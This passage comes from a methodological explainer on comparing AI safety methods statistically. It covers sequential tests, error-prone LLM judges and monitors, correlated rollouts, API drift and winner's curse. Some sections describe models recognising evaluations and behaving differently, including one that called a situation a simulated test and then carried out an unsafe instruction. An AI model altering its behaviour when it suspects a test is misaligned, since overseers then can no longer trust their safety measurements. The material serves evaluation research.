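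The calculation also assumes that, whatever has happened earlier in deployment, the agent is no more likely to pass each milestone than when it starts from the prepared state. They call this the transport assumption. Runs from prepared states can't test it, and it can fail when one hidden condition affects several stages. Suppose that in 1 of 100 rollouts a hidden condition lets the agent pass both of two stages, and that otherwise it passes neither. Separate tests would give a rate of 1 in 100 for each stage, and multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000, but the true rate of passing both is 1 in 100. Splitting estimates this rate correctly if the saved state includes the hidden condition, because it restarts only from states that the agent actually reached. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete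 the whole task.

Alignment Research Center aims to estimate failure rates from a model's internal structure, without observing any failures. In its example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure would be meaningless if the features had a common cause, because they would not be independent. The organisation reported that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling in its experiments.

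### Cheap verdicts and random audits

Sometimes the rollouts already exist, but having people judge them is expensive. A cheap automated grader can score every rollout, but its errors may differ between methods. If it catches 90% of the failures of a method that fails 0.5% of the time, and 20% of the failures of a method that fails 2% of the time, the measured rates are 0.45% and 0.4%, so the worse method appears safer. Scoring more rollouts would make the evaluator more confident in this wrong ranking. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that no number of such proxy scores can guarantee finding the best system. Averaging the human verdicts doesn't help either if people mainly review suspicious cases, because those cases aren't a random sample.

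The correction is to record each rollout's chance of an audit. If fᵢ is the cheap verdict on rollout i, Yᵢ the human verdict and aᵢ the probability of an audit, the estimated failure rate over N rollouts is

(1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/N) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)/aᵢ,

where the second sum covers only the audited rollouts. Rollouts with a low chance of an audit count for more when they get one, so the grader's errors cancel on average.

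Suppose the 2% method has 10,000 stored rollouts. The grader flags 180 of the 200 failures and 98 clean rollouts. People check everything it flagged and a random 5% of the rest, for a total of 764 rollouts. They find about one of the 20 missed failures, which counts as 20 because only 5% of the unflagged rollouts were checked. The standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 0.24 percentage points, compared with 0.51 if people had checked 764 rollouts at random. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from that one heavily weighted failure, so reducing the grader's missed failures matters more than reducing its false alarms.

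When two monitors are scored on the same rollouts, people only need to check those where exactly one monitor raised the alarm, because the others can't affect the difference in miss rates. If the two monitors that miss 10% and 40% of harmful rollouts each have a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 4% of all rollouts. Ao and colleagues also find that auditing disagreements can substantially reduce human review when one label can score several systems.

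*CELEUS* (2026) combines proxy scores and audits with an anytime-valid interval. At each step it estimates the average over a fixed pool of N examples as

(known results + proxy scores for the rest)/N + (Yᵢ − fᵢ)/(N × sᵢ),

where i is the example chosen for labelling and sᵢ was its probability of being chosen. The best sᵢ is proportional to the size of the proxy's error on that example. The error is unknown in advance, so the method uses a measure of uncertainty instead. It also gives every remaining example at least 40% of an equal share of the probability, which keeps the weights bounded.

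The next table shows the median number of labels needed for an interval 5 percentage points wide on three language benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Standard betting interval | Without proxies | Full method | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

Much of the saving comes from never drawing the same example twice and reusing all the results so far. The middle version does both, and it saves 37% to 46% even though it draws examples uniformly and uses no proxy scores.

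The method reduces labeling but not model runs, because it needs the model's output for every example in the pool before it starts. At the PaperBench prices of $400 for a rollout and $66 for grading, saving 60% of the grading would cut the total cost by less than 9%. The guarantee for new scenarios also includes a correction for the limited size of the pool, based on Hoeffding's inequality. For SST-2, which has more than 68,000 examples, this correction adds 0.57 percentage points on each side even if people label every example. That is more than the failure rate of the best of the five methods.

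## What can make a valid stopping rule give a wrong answer?

A sequential test's guarantee of a 5% error risk assumes that each verdict is correct, that the pairs of rollouts are independent, and that any change in conditions affects both methods. The result is useful only if the scenarios resemble those the method will face. If one of these assumptions fails, an evaluator can follow the stopping rule exactly and still pick the wrong method, and extra rollouts may only make the wrong answer look more certain.

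### Judges that make mistakes

Suppose an automated grader, or judge, catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean rollouts. A method with failure rate p then shows a rate of

0.9p + 0.01(1 − p).

The standard pair's rates of 0.5% and 2% appear as about 1.4% and 2.8%, so a fourfold difference looks less than twofold.

If the judge makes the same errors on both methods, the measured rates are equal exactly when the true rates are equal, so the false-positive risk stays at 5%. However, the test loses power. By Wald's formula, an SPRT designed for the measured rates needs about 1,210 rollouts per method instead of 550. With the judge's errors, B accounts for 66% of the untied pairs. If the evaluator keeps the fourfold design without allowing for these errors, the likelihood ratio has almost no tendency to move either way. The test then ends by chance, and about half the time the evaluator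 concludes that the methods are equal.

When the judge's errors differ between methods, the false-positive guarantee fails too. Suppose both methods fail 0.5% of the time, but B leaves messages in the transcript that the judge mistakes for harm. The judge wrongly flags 2% of B's clean rollouts and 1% of A's. The measured failure rates are then 2.4% for B and 1.4% for A, and with enough rollouts the evaluator will almost certainly declare B worse.

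Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For failure rates it is

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate),

where sensitivity is the share of failures that the judge catches. For the 2% method this gives (2.78% − 1%)/0.89 = 2%. The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from rollouts that people have labelled, and Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in their interval. It can be very large when failures are rare. With 200 clean rollouts in the labelled set, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate alone gives the corrected failure rate a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, more than the entire failure rate of the best method. Reducing this to 0.1 points would take about 12,500 clean rollouts. If the false-alarm rate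 is the same for both methods, it cancels out of the difference between them, so a ranking needs far less calibration than an estimate of either rate.

The correction can also fail. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) notes that it is valid only when the measured rate is at least as high as the false-alarm rate. In 1,200 rollouts of the 0.5% method, the judge has a 7% chance of flagging fewer than 12, which would make the corrected rate negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns. No formula can recover a failure rate from zero flags, and in one batch this judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

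A more practical remedy is to have people check every flagged rollout. That removes the false alarms and leaves measured rates of 0.45% and 1.8%, which still have a ratio of four to one. The SPRT then needs about 610 rollouts per method, and people have to read only about 26 rollouts across both methods. This doesn't catch failures the judge missed, so the evaluator must also audit a random sample of unflagged rollouts to check that the judge misses the same share of failures for both methods.

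Asking the judge to grade each rollout repeatedly adds little information, because a judge that misreads a transcript once will probably misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found on one benchmark that ten ratings of the same item carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

### Rollouts that share a scenario

Repeated rollouts of one scenario have a similar problem. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) attributes the variation in results to two sources: some tasks are harder than others, and an agent behaves differently each time it tries the same task. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0.1, a method that fails 2% of the time overall has about a 12% chance of failing again on a scenario where it has failed once.

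With m rollouts per scenario, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

An evaluator who runs 60 scenarios 20 times each with one method gets 1,200 rollouts. If the correlation between rollouts of the same scenario is ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 1,200 rollouts carry as much information as about 414 independent ones. Repeating the same 60 scenarios more often can't raise the effective number above 60/ρ = 600, about half of what the fixed-size comparison needs.

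ρ affects a paired comparison less if both methods run on the same scenarios. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI code editing, calculates ρ from the differences between paired results, so a scenario that is equally hard for both methods doesn't increase it.

Running the same scenario repeatedly can also invalidate a sequential test's error guarantee. Suppose A always fails on one set of scenarios and B always fails on another, and each set makes up 1% of the distribution, so the methods are equally good. If the evaluator runs every scenario ten times and counts each run as a separate pair, the first scenario on which B fails produces up to ten untied pairs in a row against B. The SPRT needs only seven to stop and declare B worse. If a scenario on which A fails comes up first, the test stops after four pairs and declares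 the methods equal. Either kind of scenario is equally likely to come up first, so the false-positive risk is 50%.

The simplest solution is to draw a new scenario for every pair. If scenarios are scarce, the evaluator can average each method's repeats into one score per scenario and bet on the difference between the scores, as N-SCORE does for robot policies. Each rollout also needs a clean environment, because a trial isn't independent if the agent finds accounts or notes left by an earlier agent.

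### Changes during the test

A model behind a commercial API can change without announcement. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model endpoints (the addresses to which users send requests) over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. At that rate, an endpoint has roughly a 2% chance of changing during a two-week test. If the agent, the monitor and the judge each use a different endpoint, the chance that at least one changes is about 6%. A fault can also affect only some requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to one service.

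An evaluator who runs all of A's rollouts in the first week and all of B's in the second can't distinguish a change in the agent or the scenarios from a difference between the methods. Interleaving solves this problem by running one rollout of each method at about the same time, so that such a change affects both. The test on untied pairs remains valid because it allows the shared failure rate to vary.

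Adaptive allocation can bias comparisons when failure rates change during the test. Suppose an elimination rule drops method C in the first week, and an update in the second week doubles every method's failure rate. The surviving methods' average failure rates then rise while C's stays the same, so C may look better than the winner. The evaluator should compare two methods only on rounds in which both ran.

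Interleaving doesn't help if the change affects only one method. If B relies on a language model that its provider replaces halfway through, the old and new versions of B are different methods, and the evaluator should test the new one from the start. Fixing model versions in advance prevents this where providers allow it.

A change in the judge is easier to repair, since the evaluator can regrade all the stored transcripts with one version. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of items with known labels and regrading it whenever the provider, model version or settings change. The set must be large or contain many difficult cases to detect small changes. If the judge's false-alarm rate doubles from 1% to 2%, it will produce only two more false alarms on average in a set of 200 clean rollouts.

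The anytime-valid test by Richter and colleagues can detect changes in the model itself, because it compares new outputs with a stored baseline as often as the evaluator likes. They suggest a regulator could run it while posing as an ordinary customer, so that the provider can't prepare a special version for the inspection.

### Results that arrive late

Long rollouts can bias a sequential test when their duration depends on their outcome. Suppose methods A and B both fail in 2% of rollouts, and the evaluator starts 350 rollouts of each at once. Clean rollouts take eight hours, while failed ones take two hours for B and ten for A. After nine hours, B has about seven recorded failures and A has none, which is enough for the SPRT to declare B worse.

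To prevent this error, the evaluator has to count the pairs in their numbered order and wait for any that are unfinished. Counting each pair as soon as both of its verdicts are in isn't enough, because by the ninth hour every pair in which only B failed is complete, and no pair in which only A failed is. In general, whether a result will enter the test at a given step has to be settled before anyone sees its value, a condition that Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) express mathematically in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*.

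Under this rule, one hung rollout delays all the later ones. The evaluator therefore needs a time limit, and has to decide beforehand whether a rollout that reaches it counts as a failure. Leaving out unfinished rollouts would favour the method whose failures take longest.

Some rollouts will still be running when the test stops. Their results shouldn't overturn the decision, but they are worth keeping because the decision used only earlier pairs, so the stopping rule hasn't distorted this later sample. If 280 pairs of the standard methods are still running, they will produce on average one or two failures of A and five or six of B.

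### Scenarios that don't match deployment

A ranking applies only to the scenarios and attackers in the test. Suppose method A fails in 0.3% of routine tasks and 10% of attacks, while method B fails in 1% of routine tasks and 4% of attacks. A is better if attacks make up less than about 10% of all tasks; otherwise B is. A test on attacks alone would favour B whatever the share of attacks. Someone choosing between them needs both failure rates for each method and an estimate of how common attacks will be.

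Kaur makes the more general point that seeing no failures on one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless there is some reason to think the two are linked. Kaur also compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user requests. Prompts within the test sets resembled one another more than three times as strongly as they resembled the real requests. The real requests reflect ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks.

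Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much the mismatch matters at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. A standard test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For the changes it covers, the standard test was right 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the simulated conversations were right 92% of the time.

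Realistic prompts were not enough to predict the rates themselves reliably. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", which Williams and colleagues predicted in 1.7 of 100,000 conversations and later found in 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how tools worked. For GPT-5.4, their method also did no better overall than assuming that every rate would be unchanged from the previous model.

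### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias the measured rate in either direction. A model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it infers that a simulated action has no real consequences.

Test recognition can leave the ranking of two methods unchanged. If a model recognises half of all tests under either method and never fails when it does, the standard pair's measured rates fall to 0.25% and 1%. B still fails four times as often as A, but the comparison takes twice as many rollouts. The ranking can reverse when a method changes how often the model recognises a test, as a training intervention might. If the model trained with B recognises 90% of tests and the one trained with A recognises none, B's true rate of 2% is measured as 0.2%, which is below A's 0.5%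 and makes B look better.

It is unclear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other episodes. But the more obviously dangerous tasks may have prompted both the suspicion and the caution, and the paper found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model wrote that the situation was a simulated evaluation and then carried out the unsafe instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that found little effect when reasoning models say they are being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise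 the evaluation.

These studies mostly rely on what models write. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in deployment, but warns that a model that doesn't mention it may still be aware. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of awareness are only weakly related, and only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. An evaluator can at least compare how often models express suspicion under each method, and distrust the ranking if the rates differ widely. Using real conversations to simulate deployment also helps. Williams and colleagues found signs of test recognition about as often in their simulated deployments as in real use, and far more often in traditional evaluations.

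### Estimates after stopping and after picking a winner

Even when every assumption holds, the failure rates observed at the end of a sequential test exaggerate the difference between the methods. In the SPRT for the standard pair, 21% of tests end with seven trials where only B failed and none where only A failed, 19% end at nine to one, and 15% end at eleven to two. More than half of tests therefore end with an observed ratio of at least 5.5, although the true ratio is four.

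Hsu and Shekhar point out that an ordinary confidence interval may lose its coverage guarantee after early stopping. A confidence sequence keeps that guarantee, but the point estimate inside it is still biased. An evaluator who needs to publish failure rates can run another batch of trials, of fixed size, after the decision and estimate the rates from that batch alone.

Choosing the best of several methods adds another bias, the winner's curse, because the winner is usually a good method that was also lucky. If a team tests 20 versions of a monitor's prompt on 600 rollouts each, and each has a true miss rate of 2%, the best-scoring version will have about six misses on average, or 1%, so the team would report half the true rate. If it then used the same rollouts to compare that version with a rival monitor, it could easily declare a difference that doesn't exist.

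Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the winner's curse in prompt tuning in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They tuned prompts for eleven models on maths and law questions and compared the best prompt's score with a reference, which it exceeded by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average. An evaluator using the best prompt's score would have correctly judged whether tuning beat the default prompt in 109 of 176 cases, compared with 167 using SIREN, the team's own method.

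These figures probably overstate the winner's curse, because they compare the winning score with a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts rather than with the best prompt's true score. The average weights the prompts almost equally, so a prompt that scores ten points higher gets only 1.1 times as much weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap comes from averaging over the prompts instead of picking the best one. They also split the questions at random many times, each time choosing the best prompt on one part and scoring it on the rest. The original winning scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points above these held-out scores, which is a better estimate of the curse.

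SIREN also separates selection from scoring. It fixes a shortlist, repeatedly splits a fresh set of questions in two, uses one part to weight the candidates and scores them on the other. When failures are rare, this leaves little data for either step, since 600 rollouts of a method that fails 2% of the time contain only about 12 failures. Running new rollouts of the winner is simpler, and 600 of them cost $6,000 at $10 each.

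### Audits that adapt as they go

Red teams choose each attempt based on the last, so their failure counts don't estimate an average rate. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) offer a way to draw conclusions from such a search. They define a failure mode as a group of cases on which the system's average score falls below a chosen threshold. In their experiments, the group must make up at least 5% of all cases. They then test two hypotheses.

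The null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. At each step, the auditor chooses a suspicious group, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will do badly. If the hypothesis is true, every group meets the required pass rate, so no choice of groups gives the auditor a favourable bet. If the required pass rate is 99%, an auditor who bets that the true rate is 95% multiplies their wealth by 5 after each failure and by 0.96 after each pass. Three failures in the first 47 rollouts are enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level.

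The auditor's null hypothesis is that the search strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases and will keep sampling from failure modes after that. Rejecting this hypothesis means the system has passed this particular audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully reject it before case m, because a strategy that has found nothing so far might still succeed. After case m, an auditor who bets on a pass rate of 99.9% against the required 99% needs about 330 passes in a row to reject the hypothesis.

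A system that passes a weak audit can easily be mistaken for a safe one. In the experiments, flawed systems often passed when the auditor followed a fixed sampling plan, although an auditor who knew where the flaw was could find it by testing 15 to 25 cases. The two hypotheses become exact opposites only if the strategy is certain to find a failure mode eventually when one exists and the budget grows without limit. The framework also requires random draws from each group, and a red-teamer who writes a single clever prompt isn't drawing at random.

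To compare safety methods this way, the evaluator should first try the strategy on a system with a known flaw, then use the same strategy and budget on each method. Kaur calls the first step a positive control and notes that almost no laboratory reports its result. If the auditor is a language model, its instructions also have to stay the same, because *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) shows that an automated auditor's findings can depend on the background information it receives.

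### What to fix beforehand and what to report

Many of these errors come from decisions made after seeing some results. A plan published before the first rollout prevents them. For the standard pair it might contain:

- **Hypotheses:** the methods fail equally often, or B fails four times as often, on a named distribution of scenarios and attackers.
- **Smallest difference that matters:** a fourfold ratio, with the reason for choosing it.
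- **Verdicts:** what counts as a rollout and as a failure, which version of the judge to use, which rollouts people will check, and how to count crashes and timeouts.
- **Allocation:** one rollout of each method on a new scenario for every pair, with the pairs counted in numbered order.
- **Stopping:** an SPRT on untied pairs, with thresholds of 19 and 1/19.
- **Maximum budget:** 1,500 pairs, after which the result is "undecided".
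- **Estimates:** another 500 pairs after the decision, used only to estimate the two failure rates.

With more than two methods, the plan also needs the rule for choosing the next method and the correction for multiple comparisons.

Williams and colleagues, for example, registered three hypotheses in advance and reported that the data did not support the first, which was that their forecasts would beat the previous model's rates. They also disclosed that their forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release, so readers can discount the results accordingly.

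The final report should cover every rollout, including pilots, crashes and abandoned tests. An evaluator who abandons tests that start badly and runs up to five in total has a 23% chance of at least one false positive, even if the risk in each test is only 5%. If the result is "undecided", the report should state the smallest difference the test could reliably have detected, so that readers don't take the result as proof that the methods are equal.

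Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents reported how strongly repeated trials were correlated. Publishing the verdicts in their numbered order would take very little effort, and would let outsiders recalculate the likelihood ratio after every pair and check that the evaluator stopped where the plan required.
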